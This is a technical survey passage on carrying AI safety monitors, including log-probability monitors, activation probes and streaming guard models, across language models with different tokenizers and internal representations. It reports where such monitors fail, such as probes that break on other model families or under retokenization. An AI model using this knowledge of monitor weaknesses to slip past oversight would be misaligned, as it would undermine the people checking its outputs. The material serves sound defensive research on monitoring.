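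Bits per character can be compared across models, but not across languages. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.85 bits per character for a small OLMo model on English text and 3.50 for a small Qwen model on Chinese. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so 3.50 bits per character is only about 1.2 bits per byte. Bits per byte is the safer measure if one threshold has to cover several languages, though languages may still need separate thresholds.

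Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained two models with a billion parameters, one on single bytes and one on ordinary tokens. They measured each model's loss on real text, as the negative log-probability in bits, and spread each token's loss evenly over its bytes. On the byte model, 57% of the text had a loss below 0.1 bits per byte and 7.4% had a loss above 4. On the token model, the shares were 16% and 2.4%. A monitor that counted bytes with a loss above 4 bits would therefore find about three times as many on the byte model. When Wang and colleagues averaged the byte model's losses over the stretches of text that the token model treats as single tokens, most of the gap between the models disappeared.

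### Adding up over words

That result suggests a remedy that takes little compute. A monitor can divide the text into words and add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each word. In the 12-letter example, both models then get −3.91 for the word, and their minimum and lowest *K*% scores agree again if they are computed over words instead of tokens. The sum loses the detail inside the word, so it no longer shows that Model B was most uncertain about the first piece.

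Token boundaries don't always match word boundaries. Most tokenizers attach the space between two words to the second word, so a token like "vin" doesn't show whether the word is complete or will continue as "vinegar". In Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words, one token can cover several words, and there is no exact way to divide its log-probability among them.

*Transducing Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for computing probabilities over units other than tokens. It describes the units with a finite-state transducer, a simple machine that reads text one symbol at a time and writes out a converted version, for example with a marker between words. The method then adds up the probabilities of all the token sequences that lead to a given output. The calculation can be exact for bytes, but it is approximate for words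 as linguists usually define them, because whether a period ends a word or belongs to "Dr." or "3.50" depends on the surrounding text. The approximation drops unlikely sequences, so it can only underestimate the probability of a stretch of text. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) uses the same method for research on reading, where the natural unit is also not a token.

Activations can be pooled similarly, by averaging the vectors of all tokens in a word. Pooling into a fixed number of blocks, as the activation monitor ACT-ViT does, also makes the number of rows equal but aligns the text only roughly. Neither method corrects for the models' different coordinate systems.

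### One text, many splits

So far each model has had one way of splitting a text. In fact a vocabulary usually allows many. GPT-2's vocabulary can spell "Hello, world" in 78 ways, according to Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*. The tokenizer always picks the same one, the canonical split, but the model gives the others some probability as well. The probability of a string *s* is therefore a sum over every token sequence *t* that spells it:

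*P*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*t*)

This sum includes every split, so it doesn't depend on how the text is segmented. A score that uses only the canonical split differs somewhat. On the first 4,000 bytes of a set of Wikipedia articles, Vieira and colleagues got 0.76 bits per byte for Llama-3.2-1B from the canonical split and about 0.64 when they counted other splits as well. The difference ranged from 0.12 to 0.17 bits per byte across the four models they tested, which could be enough to change the result of a monitor with a tight threshold.

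A model can respond very differently to different splits of the same text. Given "Hello", OLMo2-1B assigns a probability of 0.03 to the token " world". Given "Hello wor", it assigns only 0.0005 to "ld", even though the extra letters should make "world" more likely. The tokenizer never produces " wor" followed by "ld", so the model never saw that pair in training. GPT-2 has the same problem with the proverb about the one-eyed man. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", it assigns " one" a probability of 0.98, but if the prompt ends with an extra space, the probability of "one" falls to 0.0000005.

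An operator could cause tokenization problems by accident. If a logging system cuts a long answer in the middle of a word, the next token will have a very low probability, and a gray-box monitor may flag it. Retokenizing a saved answer can also produce a different sequence from the one the model generated, with different activations. It seems safest to save the original tokens along with the text.

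### Converting tokens to bytes

A more thorough solution is to convert every model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte. All models would then have the same vocabulary and the same rows, and none would need retraining.

The difficulty is that the text so far may end in the middle of a token. Suppose it ends in "vin", and the model had given these probabilities to the tokens that could have started there: "vinegar" 0.30, "vin" 0.10, "vine" 0.05 and "vinyl" 0.05. The total probability of "vin" is 0.50. The next letter is "e" if the token was "vinegar" or "vine", or if it was "vin" and the token after it starts with "e". If that last event has a probability of 0.02, the total for "vine" is 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.352, and

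*P*(next letter is "e") = 0.352 / 0.50 ≈ 0.70

Feeding the model the token "vin" and looking at what comes next would have given 0.02.

Vieira and colleagues call the set of token sequences in such a sum a covering. Each sequence spells out at least the text so far, and only its last token may extend past the end of that text. Coverings can be very large. The one for "Hello, worl" under GPT-2 has 36,608 sequences, but the most likely sequence holds 98% of the probability. Their practical algorithm therefore moves through the text one character at a time and keeps only the best *K* groups of sequences. On Llama-3.1-8B, it processed 27 bytes per second with *K* = 8 and 6 bytes per second with *K* = 64, with nearly the same results. At 27 bytes per second, an English answer of 500 tokens would take more than a minute, which is too slow for most live monitoring.

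*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of sequences by counting only those the tokenizer could have produced. The algorithm searches backward from the end of the text. Once it has chosen a last token, it can stop searching, because the text before that token has only one canonical split. After this first search, each further byte takes a constant number of model runs.

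ByteSampler, the method of Hayase and colleagues, uses the same restriction with two shortcuts. The first relies on byte-pair encoding, the scheme behind most current tokenizers, which builds tokens by repeatedly merging neighboring pieces. Under this scheme, a token sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighboring tokens is, and checking a pair takes constant time. The second is that text more than a certain distance from the end has only one possible split, so the algorithm keeps a single token sequence for that text and a few alternatives for the rest. On random 100-character strings, ByteSampler needed an average of 0.72 tokens more than ordinary processing, compared with 2.09 for the method of Phan and colleagues and about 10³⁰ for the full covering.

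*Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) describes a version that takes even less compute because it needs no extra model runs. It calculates the probability of each possible first byte of a token by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that start with that byte. For later bytes, it does the same with only the tokens that match the text so far. This ignores the chance that a shorter token has already ended and a new one has begun, so only the first byte's probabilities are exact.

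| Method | Cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full covering (Vieira and colleagues) | Can grow exponentially with length | Nothing |
| Best *K* groups (Vieira and colleagues) | Length × *K* × vocabulary size | Unlikely splits |
| Backward search (Phan and colleagues) | Constant number of model runs per byte after the first search | Splits the tokenizer never produces |
| ByteSampler (Hayase and colleagues) | Constant per byte | Splits the tokenizer never produces |
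| Single pass (*Breaking the Token Ceiling*) | No extra model runs | Some continuations after the first byte |

The backward search and ByteSampler, which papers call "exact", are exact only if the model gives no probability to non-canonical splits. That is nearly true in many cases. OLMo2-1B's loss rose from 0.85 to 0.87 bits per character after conversion, and converted models did about as well as the originals on most benchmarks. Mistral-7B stayed within 0.3 points of its original score on five tasks, although Llama-2-7B lost 2.6 points on math problems. Part of that drop may be because always picking the most likely byte can lead to a different answer from always picking the most likely token.

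### What a monitor would gain from bytes

A monitor that needs only a text's total log-probability, or that total divided by the text's length in bytes, can add up the token log-probabilities without converting them to byte probabilities. Conversion is useful when the monitor reads whole distributions, as LOS-Net does. Every distribution would then have 256 entries, one for each byte value, in the same order for every model. The monitor would no longer have to sort the probabilities or match tokens, and each probability would still correspond to a known byte value.

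Byte distributions from different models are similar enough to combine. Hayase and colleagues averaged the distributions of three small models with different tokenizers, and the combination beat the best of the three on five of seven tasks. But the experiments in these papers cover text generation, code completion and model training, not monitoring, so they don't show that a monitor would transfer better if it worked on bytes.

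A practical drawback is that one choice between tokens now covers several rows. If a model's first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.9 and "Sure" with probability 0.1, the first byte is "S" in either case. The difference appears only in the second row, as 0.9 for "o" and 0.1 for "u". LADE would therefore have to read several positions instead of one.

A monitor that sees only the 20 most likely tokens can still estimate first-byte probabilities by adding up those tokens' probabilities. Each estimate is too low by at most the total probability of the missing tokens. As with LOS-Net, leaving out the other tokens matters more for detecting contamination than for checking the model's own answers.

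*Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) explains why developers can rarely keep an existing monitor unchanged by converting the bytes into the old model's tokens. Each position would need a probability for every token in the old vocabulary, typically 30,000 to 250,000 of them, and any errors in the byte probabilities would compound. But if the new model's vocabulary contains every token of the old one, the algorithm in *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) efficiently gives exact probabilities, with a constant number of model runs per token. Otherwise, developers would probably do better to train the monitor on bytes from the start.

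### Attaching labels to text instead of tokens

Tokenization also affects training labels. Some guard models check an answer while the main model is still writing it, and they often learn from labels that mark the first unsafe token by its position in one tokenizer's sequence. If a developer rebuilds the guard on a base model with a different tokenizer, a label at position 37 may fall in the middle of another word.

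Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, avoid this by labeling stretches of text. Their guard model, StreamGuard, reads the beginning of an answer and predicts how harmful the rest is likely to be. To label a beginning *y* of an answer to prompt *x*, they had four language models continue it four times each, and an existing guard model scored the 16 complete answers from 0 to 1. The label is the average:

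label(*x*, *y*) = (1/16) Σ harm(*x*, *y* + continuation)

Kavumba and colleagues labeled the beginning of a text with the average score of its continuations. If 12 continuations of "First, mix the bleach with" score 1 and four score 0, the label is 0.75. They used Llama 3's tokenizer to choose where to place the labels. For base models from the Gemma and Qwen families, they converted each labeled beginning back into text and split it again with the new model's tokenizer.

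The table gives the results for the smaller models. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught, and 100 is perfect. The last column uses harmless answers that superficially resemble harmful ones.

| Base model | Labels placed with | F1, prompts | F1, answers | Unsafe answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-1B | Its own tokenizer | 86.4 | 80.2 | 5.5% | 6.3% |
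| Gemma3-0.3B | Llama 3's tokenizer | 79.9 | 75.3 | 4.8% | 11.6% |
| Gemma3-1B | Llama 3's tokenizer | 85.1 | 81.3 | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama 3's tokenizer | 82.3 | 79.4 | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3's tokenizer | 85.8 | 80.1 | 3.9% | 8.2% |

Gemma3-1B, with borrowed labels, did better on answers than the Llama model that had its own labels, so borrowed labels work. The table can't show whether they hurt performance, because there is no Gemma or Qwen guard with labels from its own tokenizer. Gemma may have done better because it is a better base model for this task.

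Other evidence suggests that the exact position of the labels matters little. When Kavumba and colleagues labeled only every eighth token after the first for an 8-billion-parameter Llama guard, its average F1 on answers was 81.9, the same as with much denser labels. If the guard works as well without most of the labels, it probably doesn't matter much that some fall inside another tokenizer's tokens.

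This is a weaker kind of reuse than zero-shot transfer. The labels carry over, but each guard was fully trained on its new base model. Reusing the labels still avoids considerable computation, since each one takes 16 generated continuations and 16 judgments.

### Models without a fixed tokenizer

Some language models read and write bytes directly, which makes conversion unnecessary. The simplest design is an ordinary transformer with one position per byte. Other designs group the bytes inside the model. In the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), the first layers combine bytes into chunks of varying length, the large middle layers process the chunks, and the last layers turn them back into bytes. H-Net has a similar structure and learns where to put the chunk boundaries.

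A gray-box monitor's threshold would probably need less adjustment between two byte models than between two token models, because the byte models' losses are more alike. Wang and colleagues measured the share of text with a loss below 0.1 bits per byte. It was between 56% and 59% for four byte models, including BLT and two versions of H-Net, and between 16% and 29% for four token models, although the token models also differed more in size.

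White-box monitors benefit less. The middle layers of BLT and H-Net have one activation per chunk, and two models can put the chunk boundaries in different places, so the segmentation problem recurs inside the model. Even a plain byte transformer seems to form its own chunks. When Wang and colleagues had their byte transformer copy text with the spaces removed, attention in the middle layers concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words. They then restricted 7 of the model's 28 layers to averages over stretches of about four bytes, without retraining, and it performed almost as well as before. A probe that reads a byte in the middle of a word may therefore get much less information than one that reads the last byte.

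Byte models are still uncommon, partly because a typical token contains about four bytes, so a byte model has to process about four times as many positions. Token models also had a lower loss for the same training compute. But developers can now convert existing models. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (Bao, Leng and colleagues, 2026) turned Llama, Qwen and OLMo models into byte models with about 125 billion bytes of training text. The converted models kept most of the originals' performance. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) converted a 27-billion-parameter model by cutting the vocabulary to 384 entries, keeping the architecture of the layers between input and output, and continuing training. The new model is better at spelling and similar tasks, but slower.

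Converting a model to read bytes instead of tokens can break a probe even if the activations keep their old length and much of their old coordinate system. A probe that averaged over tokens would average over bytes, so a 12-letter word that used to count once would count 12 times, and most of the activations in the average would come from the middle of a word. Averaging within each word first would restore the old weighting, but the developer would still have to retest the probe.

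## Comparing activations through shared reference examples

Converting tokens to words or bytes lines up the positions in two models' text, but the numbers in an activation still mean different things in each model. To compare activations despite this, we can run the same reference examples, called anchors, through every model and describe each new activation by its similarity to the anchors' activations in that model. If a prompt's activation is close to those of several malware requests in one model, it may well be close to those of the same requests in another, even if the two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions and different coordinate systems.

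### Rotating a model without changing it

Some of the difference between coordinate systems is pure relabeling. It comes from the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and then adds its output to. Most probes read snapshots of this vector. Call it *x*, and let a layer compute

*F*(*x*) = *W*ₒᵤₜ σ(*W*ᵢₙ *x*)

where *W*ᵢₙ and *W*ₒᵤₜ are weight matrices and σ is the nonlinear step between them. Now choose an orthogonal matrix *Q*, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Its transpose *Q*ᵀ reverses the rotation. Replace *x* with *Qx*, *W*ᵢₙ with *W*ᵢₙ*Q*ᵀ, and *W*ₒᵤₜ with *QW*ₒᵤₜ. As the derivation in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows, the layer then computes

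*QW*ₒᵤₜ σ(*W*ᵢₙ*Q*ᵀ*Qx*) = *Q F*(*x*)

which is its old output, rotated. Adding this to the stream gives *Qx* + *QF*(*x*) = *Q*(*x* + *F*(*x*)), so the next layer also receives a rotated version of its old input. The same substitution works for attention. At the end, the output matrix reverses the rotation and the model's probabilities are the same as before. *ARO* (2026) points out that the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix must all use the same *Q*, because they share one stream.

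This is exact only if normalization, the step that rescales the stream before each layer uses it, meets certain conditions. RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent models, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation doesn't change. It also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which would break the symmetry, so *QuaRot* (2024) first absorbs those scales into the neighboring weights. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which treats one direction differently from all the others. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites this subtraction as multiplication by a fixed matrix and absorbs the matrix into the neighboring weights, leaving only RMSNorm.

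A monitor should therefore give the same score after any such rotation, though separately trained models differ by more than a rotation.

### Describing an activation by its angles

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, proposed a description that meets this requirement. They had noticed that when they trained the same small network several times from different random starting weights, the coordinates changed but the angles between examples stayed nearly the same. They therefore chose a list of anchors *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ and described each example *x* by

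*r*(*x*) = (sim(*h*(*x*), *h*(*a*₁)), …, sim(*h*(*x*), *h*(*a*ₖ)))

where *h* is the activation and sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The list has one entry per anchor, however wide the model is, and the 12th entry refers to the same anchor in every model.

A two-dimensional example shows what the angles ignore. Let *h* = (1, 0), with anchors (1, 1) and (0, 1).

| Change to all three vectors | *h* | Anchors | Angles |
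|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 45° and 90° |
| Quarter turn | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) and (−1, 0) | 45° and 90° |
| Both axes doubled | (2, 0) | (2, 2) and (0, 2) | 45° and 90° |
| First axis doubled | (2, 0) | (2, 1) and (0, 1) | 26.6° and 90° |
| (0, 1) added | (1, 1) | (1, 2) and (0, 2) | 18.4° and 45° |

Rotating or uniformly scaling the activations doesn't affect the comparison, but stretching one axis or shifting every activation does. An operator can cancel a shift by first subtracting each model's average activation. *Relative Representations* (2024) cancels stretching by dividing each coordinate by its spread over a batch of examples, but rotation can then change the result unless it only reorders the axes.

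Angles also discard an activation's length, so a monitor can't use any signal that is in the length alone. They retain little information about directions the anchors don't cover. If we add a third coordinate that is zero for both anchors, the activations (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) have the same angles to both anchors, so they share an orbit and no probe on these angles can distinguish them. With 300 anchors and activations 4,096 numbers long, the anchors leave at least 3,796 independent directions uncovered. Losing this information seems to matter less in practice than one might expect, since probes on angles do about as well as ordinary probes on the model they were trained on.

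Moschella and colleagues tested the method on two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, trained on different text. With raw coordinates, looking up a word from one set in the other essentially never found the same word. When each word was represented by its angles to 300 random anchor words, the closest match was usually the same word. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right word always comes first, was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other. But a word's ten nearest neighbors in the two sets overlapped by only 34% to 39%.

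### One list of angles for the whole model

Bakker and Louizos applied the idea to monitors. Their local version uses one layer ℓ, with

*r*_ℓ(*x*) = [*s*(*h*_ℓ(*x*), *h*_ℓ(*a*₁)), …, *s*(*h*_ℓ(*x*), *h*_ℓ(*a*ₖ))]

where *s* is the angle itself instead of its cosine:

*s*(*u*, *v*) = arccos(*u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖))

The developer still has to decide which layer of the new model corresponds to ℓ. The global version avoids this by joining the activations of all *L* layers end to end and measuring one angle per anchor:

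*g*(*x*) = (*h*₀(*x*), *h*₁(*x*), …, *h*_{*L*−1}(*x*))

*R*(*x*) = [*s*(*g*(*x*), *g*(*a*₁)), …, *s*(*g*(*x*), *g*(*a*ₖ))]

For Llama-3.1-8B, *g*(*x*) has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers and *R*(*x*) has 300.

Layers with longer activations count more in this angle. The cosine between two joined vectors is a weighted sum of the cosines at the separate layers, and each layer's weight is proportional to the product of the two activations' lengths there. Suppose a model has two layers, and the activations of both the example and the anchor have length 1 at the first layer and 10 at the second. The weights are then 1/101 and 100/101. If the two activations point the same way at the first layer and are at right angles at the second, the combined angle is 89.4 degrees, almost the same as the angle at the second layer alone.

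Every layer adds to the residual stream, so its length usually grows with depth, and the global angle probably reflects late layers most. If the length grows faster in one model than in another, the angle will reflect different parts of the two networks. Scaling every layer to the same length would prevent this, but Bakker and Louizos joined the activations without scaling them.

They drew the anchors at random from the source training data, 300 for trivia and mathematics and 600 for safety. They then trained a linear probe on the source model's angles and froze it, along with the averages and spreads used to scale its inputs. Transfer is fully zero-shot because an operator can use the probe on a new model after running the anchors through that model once, without labels.

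If labeled data exists for several source models, the developer must also choose among several probes. Bakker and Louizos tested each probe on the other source models and kept the one with the best average, so the choice required no labels from the target model.

More anchors did not reliably help. Going from 100 to 400 made little difference on most of the trivia sets, and the transferred probes did best with 100 on the true-or-false-style questions of TruthfulQA. The global version has the advantage that nobody has to choose a layer, but it was not clearly more accurate than local probes whose layer Bakker and Louizos had chosen using source models. The two tied on BeaverTails, a set of safety prompts, and the global version was 1.6 points better on Toxic-chat, another such set. On mathematics it was between 0.5 and 3.4 points worse, depending on how much of the solution the probe was given.

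### How well the probes transferred

The trivia and safety tests used six instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The mathematics test used four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each model was the target once. The table gives AUROC in percent, and the last column shows results for the probe chosen on source models.

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Transferred, average source | Transferred, chosen source |
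|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 89.4 | 89.1 | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| MMLU, two options | 94.8 | 96.2 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| SciQ, two options | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| BeaverTails safety | 96.5 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 86.4 |
| Toxic-chat safety | 88.6 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| Mathematics | 77.9 | 81.8 | 75.2 | 78.0 |

In the trivia tests, the probe reads the end of a multiple-choice question and predicts which option is correct. In the safety tests, each model answers the prompts itself, a guard model labels the answers safe or unsafe, and the probe predicts those labels from the activations. In the mathematics test, the probe reads the first 128 tokens of a solution and predicts whether the final answer will be right.

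The strongest result was in mathematics, where a probe trained without any labels from the target model did as well as an ordinary probe trained on that model. For safety, the chosen probes kept 85% of the margin over guessing that anchored probes achieved when trained and tested on the same model.

When moved between the equally sized Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, anchored probes averaged 94.0% on trivia and ordinary probes averaged 48.0%, so matching dimensions alone were not enough for probes to transfer well. On safety, ordinary probes averaged 49.7%. Anchored probes scored between 82% and 90% in three of four cases, but a BeaverTails probe moved from Mistral to Llama scored 42.9%, worse than guessing. Mistral was a poor source for BeaverTails probes in general, which is one reason choosing the source model helps.

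The losses were larger at a 10% false-positive rate. Same-model anchored probes caught 82.0% of unsafe answers on BeaverTails and 65.9% on Toxic-chat, while transferred probes caught 63.5% and 53.0%. Even these figures depend on a threshold that gives exactly 10% false positives on the target model's own test answers. Because nearly all ordinary traffic is safe, an operator without labels could approximate that threshold by flagging the highest-scoring tenth of it.

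### What the trivia probes may have detected

The trivia results look strongest, but they may provide little evidence about whether probes can catch mistakes. Just before a model answers, its activations encode the option it is about to choose. Probes for that choice transferred at 98.3% to 99.9%. If a model is usually right, a probe that only reads its choice will also predict the correct option well.

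Several results fit this explanation. The models answered 95.8% of the SciQ questions correctly, 87.4% of the MMLU questions and 68.8% of the TruthfulQA questions, and transfer worked best on SciQ and worst on TruthfulQA. Across all 36 combinations of target model and trivia set, the rank correlation between the target's accuracy and the success of transfer was 0.976. The worst case was Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA, where the model answered 55.8% correctly, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and probes from the other five models averaged 46.4%.

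A test across model sizes supports the same interpretation. A probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to predict correct MMLU answers scored 68.2% on that model. Applied unchanged to a 70-billion-parameter Llama, it scored 94.8%, close to the 96.0% of a probe trained on the larger model. A probe moved from the large model to the small one scored 50.5%. This is what we would expect if the probes mostly detect which answer the model chose, because the large model chooses correctly much more often.

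Such a probe would be useless for detecting errors, since it would always agree with the model. Probes trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself still predicted the correct TruthfulQA answers well, so the activations do contain more than the model's choice, but that extra information apparently didn't transfer. The mathematics test is better evidence for error detection, since correctness there varies from one solution to the next and there is no option letter to read.

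### New prompts and new data

Bakker and Louizos also shortened the trivia prompt to the bare question and options without retraining anything. Ordinary probes lost 11.1 points on average and same-model anchored probes lost 8.1, but transferred probes changed by only about 1. Bakker and Louizos tentatively suggest that same-model probes rely partly on features specific to one model and one style of prompt. Transferred probes can't benefit from such features, so changing the prompt would affect them less.

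Anchors gave mixed results when the test data differed from the training data. Probes trained on competition mathematics and tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, reached 75.3% with anchors and 63.0% without, on the same model. Changing the model as well lowered the anchored score only to 70.5%. On safety data, anchored probes were no better than ordinary ones when only the dataset changed. When the model changed too, probes trained on Toxic-chat and tested on BeaverTails reached 79.6%, but the reverse gave only 65.1%.

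Toxic-chat consists of real user conversations, and its examples were somewhat farther from the BeaverTails anchors than BeaverTails examples were from the Toxic-chat anchors. This suggested that the anchors didn't cover the new data well enough. But in a variant of the test, drawing half the anchors from each dataset lowered the average score of the chosen probes from 75.0% to 70.4%, so better coverage isn't a reliable fix.

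### Failures on other model families

In the first tests, the source and target models came from the same small group. Bakker and Louizos then kept the safety probes fixed and applied them to three models outside that group. The table compares these fixed probes with anchored probes trained on each target.

| Target model | BeaverTails, own probe | BeaverTails, transferred | Toxic-chat, own probe | Toxic-chat, transferred |
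|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 95.1 | 79.2 | 89.6 | 87.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.6 | 63.0 | 86.9 | 72.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.2 | 57.5 | 73.1 | 66.9 |

The BeaverTails numbers are very uncertain. Each test set has 200 answers, so OLMo's 1.0% rate of unsafe answers means an average of two per set. One of its three test sets had none, and Bakker and Louizos had to leave it out. For GPT-OSS, the standard error was 12.6 points. But the rarity of unsafe answers can't fully explain the transferred probe's poor results, because about a tenth of the Toxic-chat answers were unsafe and the probe still did much worse on Gemma than Gemma's own probe.

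Transfer failed most clearly in mathematics. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred probe scored 52.4%, while a probe trained on that model's own angles scored 78.7%, so the angles contained useful information that the transferred probe didn't capture. Bakker and Louizos note that GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. But the trivia probes worked well on it, so this design doesn't prevent transfer in general. Another possible explanation is that GPT-OSS reasons before it writes a solution, so its first 128 tokens may be early planning, while the source models were already working through the problem in theirs.

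A developer with no labels from GPT-OSS would have had no obvious sign of this failure. Anchored probes held up better than ordinary ones after light fine-tuning of the same model, but that is a much smaller change than moving to another model family.

### Do models converge on shared representations?

Whether anchors work in general depends on how similar separately trained models are. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If it is right, monitors should become easier to move between models as the models improve.

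Much of their evidence came from 1,024 images and captions. For each example, they found its *k* nearest neighbors in each model and measured the overlap:

score = average over examples of (number of shared neighbors / *k*)

With *k* = 10, more capable language models agreed more with image models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity measures rise with model size even for unrelated representations. Wider models have more dimensions where similarity can arise by chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to search for the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the examples, which destroys any real correspondence, and measuring how much similarity remained. The correction reduced the correlation between a global measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA) and language-model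 capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. But even when the same examples were neighbors in different models, the distances between them did not match.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that this comparison had mixed together: whether models agree only about close neighbors or about the whole data set, and whether they agree only about which examples are related or also about exact distances. To test agreement across the whole data set, the researchers linked all the examples, for each model, into a single network with the smallest possible total distance, then counted the links that two models shared. This agreement also remained after the correction and grew with capability. Agreement was weaker, both among close neighbors and across the whole data set, when the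 distances had to match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the hypothesis claims the strictest kind of agreement, while neighbor overlap is evidence for one of the weakest.

This matters for anchored probes because an angle is a kind of distance. A linear probe multiplies each angle by a fixed weight, so it depends on the quantities that seem to differ most between models. Bakker and Louizos saw signs of the problem when they replaced the linear probe with a small neural network. After transfer, the network scored 57.7% on BeaverTails, and rescaling the angles to suit each target model raised this to 76.5%. The linear probe was much less sensitive to scale. A monitor could instead rank the anchors from nearest to farthest, since the ranking stays the same if all the angles stretch or shrink together. This would discard more information, and the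 published tests don't include it.

Models may agree only coarsely on which examples are neighbors. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) added more examples to the pool, which gave each one closer neighbors. The overlap between an image model's neighbors and a language model's fell from 13.5% with 1,024 examples to 0.8% with 15 million. The two models agreed about broad categories but not about finer distinctions. The trend toward more agreement in stronger language models also leveled off among recent ones. Agreement between two models of the same kind stayed stable as the pool grew, which is more encouraging for monitors because they usually move between language models. Still, a probe for a broad category such as violence seems more likely to transfer than one that must separate a dangerous chemistry question from an ordinary one.

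Studies of language models alone suggest that the similarity is partial and partly due to shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they were most alike in the layers that process the input, before the model produces an answer. Untrained models had a CKA similarity score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so much of the measured similarity came from the architecture. The exact figures deserve some caution because CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that concepts from the same topic clustered together in three of four models, but synonyms did so in only one. This pattern seems to reflect shared word statistics in the training data more than a shared understanding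 of meaning.

Alpman and Altun's probes for unsafe requests transferred better than their probes for sycophancy, perhaps partly because models that process a prompt similarly may still respond to it differently.

Bakker and Louizos also tested directly for shared structure. They hid the identities of 600 anchors and tried to match them between two models using only the distances between the anchors. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching. Safety probes averaged 79.0% with the recovered matches and 83.2% with the true ones. The structure was much more similar within a model family than between families. On Toxic-chat, the procedure correctly matched 46.8% of anchors within a family and 5.3% across families.

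Bakker and Louizos checked whether probes transferred better between models with more similar distances between anchors. If so, comparing those distances could warn a developer that a probe is about to fail. Over 90 combinations of model pair, dataset and random seed, the rank correlation was only 0.146, and its 95% interval included zero.

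## Learning a map from each model's activations to a shared space

Instead of describing activations by their angles to anchors, a developer can fit a small map for each model that converts its activations into common coordinates, and share the rest of the monitor. In the simplest version the map is a matrix *W*, and an activation *h* becomes

*z* = *hW*

The monitor reads only *z*. If *h* has 4,096 numbers and *z* has 128, the matrix has 524,288 weights.

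Fitting the map requires data from the new model. Some methods run both models on the same unlabeled text and find the map that best matches their activations. Others train the map as part of the monitor, which means labeling the new model's answers first.

### How ACT-ViT works

*Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca et al., 2025) presents ACT-ViT, which takes the second approach. It is designed to detect wrong answers from the activations at every layer and token of the answer. An ordinary probe reads one layer and one position, and the best choice differs between models. On questions about film roles, the strongest signal was in the middle layers near the start of the answer for Mistral-7B, in the middle layers near the end for Llama-3-8B, and in the last layers near the end for Qwen2.5-7B. Using Mistral's best position on either of the other models lowered AUROC by about 7 points.

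A monitor that reads the activations at every layer and token of an answer must handle *L* × *N* × *D* numbers, where *L* is the number of layers, *N* the number of tokens and *D* the activation width. With 50 layers, 512 tokens and a width of 4,096, that is about 105 million numbers. They form an array like a digital image, with layers as height, tokens as width, and *D* values at each point instead of three color values.

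ACT-ViT first shrinks the block to a grid of 8 by 100 positions. In a model with 32 layers, each row covers four neighboring layers, and ACT-ViT keeps the largest value in each activation dimension across the four. In the main experiments, the 100 columns hold up to 100 tokens of the answer. The model's adapter, a matrix like *W* above, then converts each of the 800 vectors to the shared width. A backbone, which is the same for every language model, compares the positions and estimates whether the answer is correct. The backbone is a small vision transformer, a network designed for images. The adapters and the backbone are trained together on labeled answers.

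### What a linear adapter can undo

One adapter serves all of a model's layers because they all add to the same residual stream, so a given coordinate should keep roughly the same meaning from layer to layer. It also serves all tokens because the model applies the same weights to each of them. This is plausible, but the experiments don't compare a single adapter with separate adapters for each layer.

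Different models need different adapters because the order of the stream's *D* coordinates is as arbitrary as their rotation. If *P* is a matrix that reorders them, *h* becomes *hP*ᵀ. An adapter with the weights *PW* cancels the change:

*hP*ᵀ*PW* = *hW*

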